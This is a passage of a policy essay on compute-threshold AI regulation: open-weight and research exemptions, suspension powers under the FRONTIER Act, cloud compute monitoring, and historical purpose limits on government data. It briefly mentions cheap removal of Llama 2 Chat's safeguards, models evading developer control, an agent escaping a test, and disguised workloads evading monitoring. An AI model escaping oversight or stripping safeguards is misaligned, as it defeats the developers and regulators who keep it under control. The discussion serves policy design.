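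The strongest objection to exempting open-source models is that the developer can't take the weights back after release. The Commission can make a provider recall a model from the market, but a recall wouldn't delete the copies on thousands of private computers. The developer also can't suspend a dangerous user or repair a safeguard in copies that other people hold. The $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed that removing safeguards can be cheap.

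Open release also shortens the time governments have to prepare. At the rate of improvement assumed earlier, a new ability takes about two years to reach models trained with a tenth of the compute. If an open model with the same ability is released three months after the first closed one, governments have three months to prepare instead of about two years.

For ordinary work such as writing code, it is partly true that criminals can already buy similar abilities from closed services, as a defender of open models could argue. It is less true for help with weapons, because closed services try to refuse such requests and can ban the people who send them.

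### Narrower exemptions

A narrower exemption, based on the open-source relief in the EU AI Act, could remove paperwork but not testing. An American drafter might write: "A developer that publishes a model's weights need not submit information it has already made public, but shall complete the tests required by this Act before publication." The exemption would also apply to open models above the threshold, which get no relief under the EU Act.

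The tests should account for how people might modify a model after release. The original New York bill would have required a large developer to test whether other people could modify its model in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. A developer releasing open weights could spend a modest sum removing the safeguards itself, then test what the model can do without them. This would cost a small developer more than a full exemption would, but only if it had trained a model above the threshold.

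Another option is to end a research exemption when the model becomes commercial. Without that limit, a drug company could give a university $90 million of computing time, the university could train a model with 10^26 operations and publish a paper, and the company could then sell the model. The original New York bill partly addressed this by making the recipient the large developer, with its duties, if the previous developer transferred full intellectual property rights and kept none. But the clause wouldn't have applied to a university that sold everything except the right to use the model in its own classes, because it would have kept one of the rights.

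The definitions and exceptions in New York's final law don't contain even that clause. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so the drug company could argue that it had trained nothing.

European law avoids this problem by basing responsibility on who puts the model on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then markets it is the provider, whoever did the training. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. An American statute could get a similar result with one sentence: "If an exemption covered a model's training, the first person to sell it or use it commercially has the duties of its developer." The drug company would then have to comply whether it sold the model or only used it to design its own drugs.

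Placing a frontier developer's duties on the first company to use a model commercially would not work well when a university publishes the model for everyone, because that company might be a five-person start-up that had only downloaded the weights. For open weights, the original developer alone should bear the duties and meet them before publication, though anyone who later retrains the model heavily is a separate case. A university would therefore lose its exemption from testing when it decided to publish weights above the threshold, but it could keep the exemption for models it only studied.

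Placing duties only on the original developer fails when that developer is abroad and ignores the law. The Commission's guidelines address a related case, in which a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, but a company builds the model into a product there anyway. That company then becomes the model's provider. This closes a gap, but it could make a small firm responsible for a systemic-risk model it did not help train. Drafters could instead bar the firm from selling the product until someone, perhaps a public testing body, has tested the model.

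A university that never publishes its model weights can still have them stolen. Its network may serve thousands of students and visitors, which makes the weights harder to protect. An exemption could free the university from the yearly audit and from publishing a risk framework, but still require it to secure the weights and report any theft.

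## Limiting what the law may be used for and what data it collects

Exemptions determine whom a compute rule covers, but a statute can also limit what officials may do to a covered developer and how they may use the information it submits. A statement of purpose does little by itself, because courts usually consult it only when another clause is unclear. The clause that grants a power must also limit it, so that officials may act only after finding a defined danger and a developer can sue if they act without that finding.

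### The definition of catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act limits its power to suspend a model in this way. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk. Besides passing the bill's threshold (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident), the feared harm must happen by one of these routes:

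- The model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary therefore couldn't suspend a model for spreading lies about a candidate or for causing a stock market crash, since the bill doesn't count a fall in share values as property damage. She also couldn't act over forty separate poisonings that killed two people each. The definition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in similar form. Another AI model doesn't count as a source, so a developer can't defend its model by showing that a rival's gives the same answer.

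The word "imminent" is a weaker limit than it seems, because the risk must be "present or impending" but the harm need only be foreseeable. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents that risk today. A drafter could apply the time limit to what the model does instead: "a substantial likelihood that, within 90 days, the model will cause such harm or give help that leads to it." The reference to help matters because a terrorist might need a year to use a recipe the model provides this week.

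The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the bill lets the government see a lot but act only on large events. For example, developers must report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. But the power to suspend depends on risk, so the Secretary can use it before any harm occurs. If an agent escaped from a test and did no damage, the Secretary could still suspend the model after finding that it was likely to cause a catastrophe. It makes sense for the duty to report to be wider than the power to suspend, because reporting burdens a developer far less.

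### Other powers that could stop a model

Limiting one power achieves little if officials can get the same result with another. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on its Fable model. LawAI, a think tank, says in a commentary that the controls amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public, and calls this a de facto licensing regime.

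Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent such workarounds. It would make the Act the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would apply whenever that risk was all or a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Any restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington.

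The clause has a gap because it depends on the official's reason for acting. An official who calls a danger imminent and catastrophic must follow section 8, but one who calls the same model a long-term threat to national security may use any other power available. Officials might also cite a different reason. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reports that Anthropic, which was fighting its designation as a "supply chain risk" to national security in 2026, won a preliminary victory in a California federal court on March 26. A developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext, but proving what officials thought can take years.

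A wider clause could cover any federal order that stops a model's release because of what the model can do, whatever risk officials cite. That would close the gap, but it would also stop the government from using export controls to keep a dangerous model from a foreign army. The clause would need an exception for exports that does not extend to domestic sales.

### A judge before or after the order

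Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have a judge decide whether to suspend an AI model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce officials could not shut down a model themselves, even after finding an imminent risk.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
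| Casualties or damage | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| Weapons listed | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Biological, with cyberattacks as a separate route |
| Other federal bodies | Barred from acting on this ground except through section 8 | Barred from suspending a model |

Critics object that, under the draft, the government might not be able to act in time. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. In June, a department stopped a model without asking a judge, which supports his argument. Stanciuc reports that safety advocates made the same complaint and that Anthropic had said by October 20 that it would revise the draft.

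A federal court can grant a temporary restraining order the same day, without hearing the other side, if the danger is urgent enough. Proving the danger would be harder than getting a quick ruling, because the department would have to persuade a judge, perhaps over a weekend, that a model few people understand could soon kill more than 50 people. The draft also gives independent evaluators up to 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

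The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, allows too little court review of provisional orders. An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and can last 45 days. During that time, a court may consider only a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer may ask for a hearing, but the Commerce Department runs it. A Commerce Secretary with a grudge against a company could delay its new model by six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

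Both problems would shrink if the Secretary could suspend a developer for seven days without a judge's approval but needed that approval to continue. A wrongly suspended developer would lose a week, and the government could still stop a dangerous model immediately, even when courts are closed.

### What cloud companies already know

A regulator can ask for many kinds of information, some much more intrusive than others.

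| Information | Who usually has it | What it shows | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payment details | Cloud company | Who rented the chips | Business relationships |
| Chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours) | Cloud company | Roughly how many operations the customer used | Size of the customer's budget |
| Type of workload | Cloud company, from hardware records | Whether the customer is probably training a model | Product plans |
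| Model size and test results | Developer | What the model can do | Trade secrets |
| Training data and users' conversations | Developer, often encrypted in the cloud | What the model learned and how people use it | Private lives of people who never rented a chip |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the records cloud companies keep for billing and maintenance are probably enough to detect large-scale training without reading customers' data. To estimate the compute, a company multiplies the chip-hours by the chip's speed. At the speed assumed in the first section, one chip performs about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 94 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for 78 days.

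The customer's bill alone gives only a rough estimate of the computation performed. If the customer used 20% of the chips' peak speed instead of the assumed 30%, the same 94 million chip-hours would produce 6.7 × 10^25 operations, and at 45% they would produce 1.5 × 10^26. Hardware records can narrow this range and help determine what the chips were doing. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of linked chips busy around the clock for weeks, whereas chips running a chatbot are busier in the afternoon than at 4 a.m.

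This method fails in several situations. Heim and colleagues say that cloud companies can't currently check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a safety test, without access to its code and data. They also treat deliberately disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning may be hard to identify from the records even when nobody is hiding anything, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as a chatbot does. Companies such as Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

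Heim and colleagues suggest that, besides keeping records, cloud companies could secure customers' models, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. They would also extend identity checks from foreign customers to domestic ones that use compute at frontier thresholds. Each added job gives a cloud company more access to its customers' work or more power over it, so a drafter should justify each one separately. The FRONTIER Act avoids the need for such justification by placing no reporting duty on cloud companies.

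### The Commerce Department's proposals of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report some of their training runs. Lu (2025) writes in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that a report would have contained the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment.

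The rule required only modest data collection, but its purpose was broad. It applied to large models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", and its examples of such activity included generating misinformation. It didn't explain how a cloud company would judge what a customer's model could do, so a cautious company might have reported a foreign advertising agency for training a large model to write persuasive copy.

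A second proposal, in September 2024, would have required American developers and owners of large clusters to report to the department every quarter. It used the 10^26 threshold from Executive Order 14110.

The department had adopted neither rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked that order and so removed the main basis for reports on training. The department could still adopt the identity checks, because they also rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation didn't affect. In autumn 2025 Lu still called the January 2024 rule a draft, and the department doesn't appear to have finalised it since.

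### Is compute monitoring constitutional?

Lu argues that the American government can probably require cloud companies to report how much compute a customer used, but probably can't make them open encrypted data.

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, so a customer challenging a cloud company's search would have to show that the company was acting as the government's agent. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned files for child abuse images, because the law required it to report images it knew about but didn't require it to search. The Commerce Department's draft likewise covered only training runs that the cloud company knew about. Lu thinks courts might well treat cloud companies as agents if a law made them inspect training data.

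The customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a lock on a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like writing it in a foreign language, which has never given a message constitutional protection. Lu replies that a translator can learn a language but nobody can guess a good encryption key.

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. Lu concludes that chip-hours and payment records are probably unprotected for the same reason, but that encrypted content is still protected.

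This is the weakest step in the argument. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court generally required a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. Those were also business records and contained no conversations, but they revealed too much about the customer's life. An annual total of chip-hours reveals very little, whereas six months of minute-by-minute hardware records might show a rival how a company builds its models and when it will release the next one. However, *Carpenter* concerned a person's movements, and the Court left *Smith v. Maryland* in place, so a company would struggle to extend the ruling to its cloud billing records.

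Lu argues that content should be protected partly because cloud computing has become so common that customers hardly choose to share their data. That argument is unconvincing for a company that rents $500 million worth of chips and negotiates its own contract. A simpler argument is that a customer who keeps the encryption key hasn't revealed the content to the cloud company. A customer who leaves data unencrypted would have to rely on rulings such as a 2010 appeals court decision that protected emails even though the provider could read them.

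The third-party doctrine also doesn't settle whether a cloud company can object to handing over its own records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave them no chance to take their objections to a neutral reviewer. In January 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required home-rental websites to send the city data on their hosts every month. A compute rule that required monthly files on every cloud customer would invite a similar challenge, while one that covered only a few very large customers would be easier to defend.

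Lu's First Amendment argument is another reason to ask for plain numbers. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the date and size of a training run. They might be stricter about a rule requiring a cloud company to say whether a model could be used maliciously, because the answer is partly opinion. Lu thinks an order to build a tool for decrypting customers' data would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. That is less certain, because courts protect code that expresses ideas more readily than code that only performs a function. Apple and the FBI argued over the question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before a court settled it.

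### Writing the data limits

The FRONTIER Act does more to protect reports from outsiders than to limit what officials may do with them. The table compares the Act's text with narrower sample wording.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| Collection from cloud companies | None | "A provider shall report a customer's name and chip-hours only if its use in 12 months exceeds one tenth of the threshold." |
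| Retention | Minimum periods for developers and assessors, no maximum for the government | "The Department shall delete each report after three years, unless it is part of an open investigation." |
| Other uses | Only staff with a "specific need to know" may see incident and risk reports | "No agency may use a report except to enforce this Act or to prevent a catastrophic risk." |
| Sharing | State attorneys general may opt in to receive reports | "No police or tax body may receive a report without a warrant, except to prevent a catastrophic risk." |
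| Access logs | None | "The Department shall record who opens each report, when and why." |
| Misuse by officials | No specific remedy | "A person whose information an official misuses may recover $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater." |

One tenth of a 10^26 threshold is about 9.4 million chip-hours. Reporting at this lower level catches a developer that splits a full-sized run evenly among three cloud companies. It also catches a company that runs a popular chatbot and trains nothing, so the first report should contain only a name and a total. If the regulator wants to know more, it can ask the customer directly, and the customer can object in court before handing anything over.

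A three-year limit on keeping records could destroy evidence about a model that turns out to be dangerous in its fourth year. The risk is smaller if developers keep the detailed records themselves. The FRONTIER Act already requires them to keep audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

The bill's "need to know" test doesn't specify what the official must need the information for, so a tax investigator checking a developer's deductions for chips might meet it. A ban on other uses would prevent that, but it needs the exception for catastrophic risk so that an official who reads about a plot to release a pathogen can call the police immediately. Export control is a harder case. Officials who learned from these reports that a foreign military laboratory was renting American chips would want to act, and many legislators would want them to. If legislators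 do want this, the statute should list export enforcement as a permitted use from the start, so that nobody has to interpret the exception too broadly to allow it.

State attorneys general also enforce consumer protection law, so they could use a report of stolen model weights to sue a company over its privacy promises. The lawsuit might be justified, but developers who expect one will have their lawyers argue that each borderline incident wasn't reportable. Requiring states to use the reports only to enforce the federal act would reduce the incentive to avoid reporting.

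Access logs work only if someone reads them, so the statute could require the department's inspector general to check a sample every year. The department should also have to notify anyone whose information an official has misused, since a cloud customer would otherwise rarely find out. Fixed minimum compensation helps because a company can rarely prove how much it lost when officials passed around its records. Courts could refuse to admit misused reports as evidence, which would give tax and police investigators much less reason to seek them.

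## Whether purpose limits on government data have held

A law that limits compute reports to one purpose will be tested most when officials badly want to use them for another. Governments have promised similar limits on their own records for more than a century, with mixed results.

| Data | Original limit | Other use officials wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census answers | Statute for businesses (1909), proclamation for individuals (1910) | Finding draft evaders, wartime surveillance | Broken in the First World War; suspended from 1942 to 1947; no comparable release known since |
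| US tax returns | Statute with exceptions (1976) | Finding immigrants to deport | 47,289 addresses shared in 2025 before courts stepped in |
| Medicaid records | Agency policy and assurances to applicants | Finding immigrants to deport | A court allowed some sharing; officials shared more than it allowed |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | Minister's assurance (2020) | Murder investigation | Police powers overrode the assurance; a 2021 law then narrowed them |
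| German truck tolls | Statute, tightened in 2004 | Murder and other serious crime | Ban held despite repeated attempts to lift it |
| Social Security number | Stated purpose only (1936) | Taxes, benefits, banking, driving licences | Became a general identifier |

### The American census

In the 1910 census, a statute protected businesses' returns, but individuals had only a promise. According to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009), federal officials investigating large corporations soon after 1903 wanted to read manufacturers' census returns, and the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the census director to let them. The director refused because the bureau had promised secrecy, and the cabinet sided with him. Congress then restricted business returns to statistical use and let only sworn census employees read them. For individuals, President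 Taft issued a proclamation assuring them that the census had nothing to do with taxes, army service or law enforcement.

During the First World War, officials used individuals' answers to the 1910 census to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. They argued that the statute protected only business data and that Taft's proclamation had no legal force. The comparison with business data is imperfect because business returns would have been little help in finding draft evaders, but the officials themselves cited the lack of a statute protecting individuals' answers as their defence.

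Congress gave individuals' census records statutory protection in 1929. Ten years later the FBI and military intelligence began pressing the Census Bureau to relax it. The census director, William Lane Austin, resisted until he was forced out after the 1940 election, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Super Punch's *Secret use of census info helped send Japanese Americans to internment camps* (2019). His successor, J.C. Capt, supported the change. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Commerce Secretary give census records to any agency that needed them for the war. The bureau had helped lobby for this provision, Anderson and Seltzer told the Los Angeles Times (2007).

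The bureau also supplied block-by-block figures, without names, showing where Japanese Americans lived in seven states, which helped the government intern them. But in August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, citing a threat against President Roosevelt, asked for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau delivered the list within seven days. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, the threat was 17 months old by then, and the man who had made it had been in hospital with schizophrenia.

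The wartime power ended in 1947, and in 1954 the confidentiality rules became part of Title 13, the code that governs the census today. An employee who reveals someone's answers now faces up to five years in prison. The 1954 law still contained language that authorised individual-level releases, and Congress did not remove most of it until 1976, according to Anderson.

One of those gaps concerned the copies of census forms that companies kept in their own files. The Federal Trade Commission demanded these copies from the St. Regis Paper Company, which it was investigating. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the law protected only the copies held by the Census Bureau. Congress changed the law the following year to protect companies' copies too.

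Title 13 has withstood several challenges since. In 1980, FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant, and an employee held them off until their superiors settled the matter without releasing any confidential answers. In 1982, the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see the bureau's address lists. In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, didn't override census confidentiality.

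No release of named people's answers under Title 13 has come to light. This is only moderately reassuring, because the 1943 list stayed secret for more than sixty years. Census officials had long denied ever giving out names, and the bureau had no record of the release. Anderson and Seltzer found the proof in the Commerce Department's files.

The bureau also has its own reason to resist other agencies. Answering the census is compulsory, but the bureau's chief scientist told a court in 2021 that a complete count depends in practice on households cooperating voluntarily (The Census Project's *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data* (2021)). That incentive can fail if the director wants to help the other agency, as Capt did.

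### American tax records

Congress rewrote section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against his opponents. The new version made returns confidential, with a long list of exceptions. One exception lets the IRS share tax information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Investigators normally need a judge's order to get what a taxpayer has told the IRS. They need only a written request from the head of their agency to get information from other sources, and the statute treats a taxpayer's name and address the same way.

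In 2025 the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed an agreement to use that exception. The agreement led the acting IRS commissioner to resign, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289, or 3.7%.

The exception requires the requesting agency to provide the taxpayer's address. But the IRS checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could be a postal code. It made about 90% of the matches by name and taxpayer number, without checking the address itself. The IRS later admitted that some of ICE's entries had no street name or read "Unknown Address". It estimated that fewer than 5% of the disclosures involved such entries, which could mean more than 2,000 people. The Congressional Research Service's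 *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) gives these figures and most of the rulings below.

| Court | What it considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| District court, Washington, November 2025 | The IRS's procedure for matching records | IRS may share only in strict compliance with the statute |
| District court, Massachusetts, February 5, 2026 | What ICE may do with the addresses | ICE may not view, copy or use them |
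| D.C. Circuit, February 24, 2026 | The text of the agreement | Probably lawful; no injunction |
| D.C. Circuit, September 8, 2026 | The IRS's procedure again | Probably unlawful; November order upheld |
| First Circuit, argued October 7, 2026 | The Massachusetts order | Apparently undecided in early December |

The two rulings from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, are consistent. In February the judges held that the statute plainly allows the IRS to disclose an address after a valid request, and they refused to limit the number of requests because Congress hadn't. In September a panel found that ICE's requests probably weren't valid. ICE hadn't had to supply addresses, and the IRS hadn't confined disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation, as the statute requires. A single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses.

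The government complained that the order would hinder law enforcement. The judges replied, "That's a gripe with Congress, not the court" (quoted in FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*). ICE could still use the exception if it supplied a real address for each person and named the agent working on each case. The effort of meeting those requirements provides most of the protection. At the October hearing, the First Circuit's judges suggested that the government's reading could expose almost anyone's returns (Manganis, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

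### Medicaid records

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, had no comparable statute keeping its records from ICE. People enrolling were explicitly told that the government wouldn't use their information for immigration enforcement, as the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* notes. Since at least 2013, ICE had also had a policy against using it that way, according to a ruling described in MyAttorneyUSA's *basic medicaid data can be shared with ice* (2026).

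In June 2025 health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, personal data on millions of Medicaid enrollees in a handful of states. A July agreement gave the department daily access to the records of all 77 million enrollees. The government announced neither step, and a group of states sued after the Associated Press revealed the sharing (The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*).

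Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in August. In December he let the agencies resume sharing data about people living in the country unlawfully, but only their addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, Medicaid numbers and immigration status. He found that statute clearly authorised this and that the agencies had now explained their change of policy. The old assurances had delayed sharing this information by less than five months. He still barred the agencies from sharing medical details or anything about citizens and lawful permanent residents, because the government hadn't explained what else it would share or why ICE needed it.

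Health officials soon broke the order. On January 7, 2026, two days after the full ban ended, they sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some living in the country legally. ICE passed data from it to Palantir, a company whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. By July, health officials had mistakenly sent the same file again. ICE deleted it, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies from January (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to be sure the agency had found every version. Palantir told NPR that it had purged its copy (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026).

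In September Chhabria ruled that ICE also couldn't have the records of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. Days later he told the two sides to agree on the scope of his order, because he wasn't sure how it applied to immigrants who were brought to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation (Lotshaw 2026, *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*).

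The judge's December ruling placed no limit on data from the 28 states that hadn't sued, according to Vollers in *ICE is using Medicaid data to find out where immigrants live*. Vollers also describes a pregnant woman in Chicago who delayed her first prenatal visit until the third trimester because she feared that enrolling would expose her husband to deportation. By then she had complications that earlier care could have addressed. The clinic reported her case in a court filing supporting the states, but a single case can't show how many patients stayed away.

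### Singapore's contact-tracing app

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app that exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby phones so health officials could find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. The minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in June that the data was purely for contact tracing. By the end of the year most residents were using the app or a small token that did the same job.

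On January 4, 2021, another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police demand almost any information they need, and it had no exception for TraceTogether. Balakrishnan said the next day that he hadn't thought of the code when he gave his assurance. The police had already sought the data in one murder case.

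Within a month, Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious offence, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison. The law gave residents more protection than the criminal code had, but less than the minister had promised. The government ended the programme in 2023 and deleted the identifiable data, except for data it kept in connection with the murder case.

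### German truck tolls

In 2005, Germany began using satellite positioning to charge trucks for driving on motorways. The system records where each truck has been, and roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles to catch those that haven't paid. The toll law of 2002 restricted the data to toll purposes. But in 2003, before the system was running, a local court in Gummersbach held that investigators could obtain toll data under the ordinary rules of criminal procedure. Parliament responded in 2004 by amending the toll law to bar anyone from transferring, using or seizing the data under any other law. When investigators sought toll data again in 2006, a regional court in Magdeburg refused.

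Two interior ministers then tried to change the law. Wolfgang Schäuble wanted to open the data to the police after a truck driver killed a car park attendant in 2005. Hans-Peter Friedrich proposed the same thing during coalition talks in 2013 but dropped it after public criticism. That summer, the police had caught a driver who had fired at hundreds of vehicles on motorways over several years by setting up their own number plate readers instead of using toll data.

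The ban can make crimes harder to solve. In 2017 Austrian toll records helped the police identify a truck driver who had murdered a woman in Austria and another in the German town of Endingen. German investigators couldn't have used their own country's records in this way. The case prompted new calls to lift the ban, but parliament kept it in a major revision of the toll law in 2023 and has probably kept it since.

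### The Social Security number

The United States government began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings and calculate their pensions. For about 25 years from 1946, the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification, but the notice had no legal force.

In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number in any new system for identifying people. The IRS adopted it in the early 1960s, and the armed forces later used it in place of service numbers. Banks began collecting it to comply with tax and anti-crime rules. The notice saying the card was not for identification disappeared from new cards in 1972.

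Congress tried to stop the spread of Social Security number use in the Privacy Act of 1974, which barred government agencies from denying people a benefit for refusing to give their number. But the ban exempted older record systems that already required the number, and any use required by federal statute. In 1976, the same act that made tax returns confidential let states use the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences.

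A national identity number emerged without anyone deciding to create one, because each agency needed a way to tell people apart and using an existing number cost less than inventing another. A purpose limit that requires someone to object to every new use is weak against this kind of growth, because each new use seems too small to fight over.

### What made the difference

These cases show where the failures began, but not how often purpose limits fail, because limits that officials obey rarely make the news.

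Taft's and Balakrishnan's assurances failed because they couldn't override existing legal powers. The first German toll law was a statute, but it only stated a purpose, and a court decided that ordinary police powers still applied. Parliament fixed this by expressly excluding other laws. A legislature can repeal its own limit, as Congress did in 1942, but Schäuble and Friedrich at least had to make their proposals openly, and both proposals failed.

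The tax case depended mostly on exceptions already in the law. Drafters usually expect an exception to cover only a few requests, but section 6103 didn't stop ICE from asking for 1.28 million addresses at once. The procedural conditions helped because they were specific enough for a court to see that the government hadn't met them. Judges would have had much less to enforce if the law had used a vaguer phrase, such as "for legitimate law enforcement purposes".

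Criminal penalties have worked against individual leakers. In January 2024, a court sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who gave reporters the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, to five years in prison. Criminal penalties are a weaker threat to officials carrying out government policy, because the government's own prosecutors decide whom to charge. In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit warned that the government and its personnel face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful violations. That warning may lead officials to seek written legal advice before releasing files.

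Courts can help only if someone finds out about the sharing and can sue. The Medicaid states relied on a journalist's discovery, and the people on the 1943 list never had a chance to object. Challengers who do find out may still not win in time. A New York judge refused to stop health officials from sharing aid recipients' data because the nonprofits that sued hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. In the tax case, the first injunction came months after the IRS had shared the addresses. The order now requires advance notice of further disclosures, so the court can act before the IRS shares more data.

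Holding no data is the most reliable protection. In late 2021, police in Mainz, Germany, who were seeking witnesses to a fatal fall outside a restaurant, persuaded the local health office to obtain the guest list from a check-in app, although a statute reserved such data for tracing infections. Prosecutors later apologised. Germany's official tracing app, by contrast, kept contact records on users' phones, so officials had no central list to ask for. In the 1920s, when a congressional committee threatened to subpoena figures that the American labour statistician Ethelbert Stewart had collected from car makers, he is said to have answered, "You do, and I'll burn them first" (Anderson and Seltzer).

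Data is harder to delete once it has spread, as ICE's search for the January file showed. Deletion also has a drawback, because investigators can't use a deleted record to solve a murder.

### How far compute records resemble personal data

Compute reports mostly describe companies, which most privacy laws don't protect. The worst harms in these cases, such as internment, deportation and delayed medical care, have no close equivalent for companies. But companies, like people, answer less fully if they expect one agency to pass their answers to another. Anderson told Scientific American that a company whose census return ended up with antitrust officials wouldn't provide the information next time. A compute regulator would have the same problem with reports of borderline incidents.

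Among these cases, tax returns are the closest precedent for compute reports. The government requires both and uses them to enforce the law against whoever files them, and other agencies would have obvious uses for both. A compute regulator couldn't rely on the strict separation between statistics and enforcement that protects census answers, because a statistical agency never needs to act against anyone it surveys.

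However, the wording that stopped ICE would protect an AI developer less. ICE asked for so many addresses that it couldn't show the recipient was working on each case. An official who wanted one disliked AI company's reports could easily name an investigator and supply the company's address. With only a few dozen developers, such targeted misuse is more likely than a mass request. Requiring a judge to approve each disclosure would be a better safeguard, and with so few companies it would take little court time.

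Developers can defend themselves better than Medicaid patients can, because they have lawyers and can show a court what a leaked trade secret would cost them. They may still hesitate to sue an agency that could suspend their next model. And unless they are told about a disclosure before it happens, they will have no chance to stop it, just as the people on the 1943 list had none.

Cloud customers' records are more like personal data, especially if a rule requires names, payment details and IP addresses from foreign individuals. An immigration or tax investigator could use these records the way ICE used Medicaid addresses. If the regulator gave every customer a permanent number, other agencies might adopt it for their own files, as they did with the Social Security number. They would be much less likely to do so if the regulator numbered training runs instead.

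Compute totals stop being useful sooner than most personal data. A run that was near the frontier in 2026 will interest few regulators by 2032, whereas a person may live at the same address for decades. Deleting compute records early therefore does less harm, unless a model turns out to have been dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to keep their audit reports for years. An antitrust or tax investigator who couldn't get a report from the Commerce Department might get around that limit by subpoenaing the developer's copy, as in the St. Regis case. A ban on other uses should cover that copy too, but not the ordinary invoices and emails behind the report. Otherwise, a developer could keep evidence of a crime from investigators by attaching it to an audit.

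## Sunset clauses and compulsory renewal

Most laws stay in force until a legislature repeals them, so a compute rule that has expanded to cover hospitals and universities will keep covering them if nobody acts. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending a law, or part of one, on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it.

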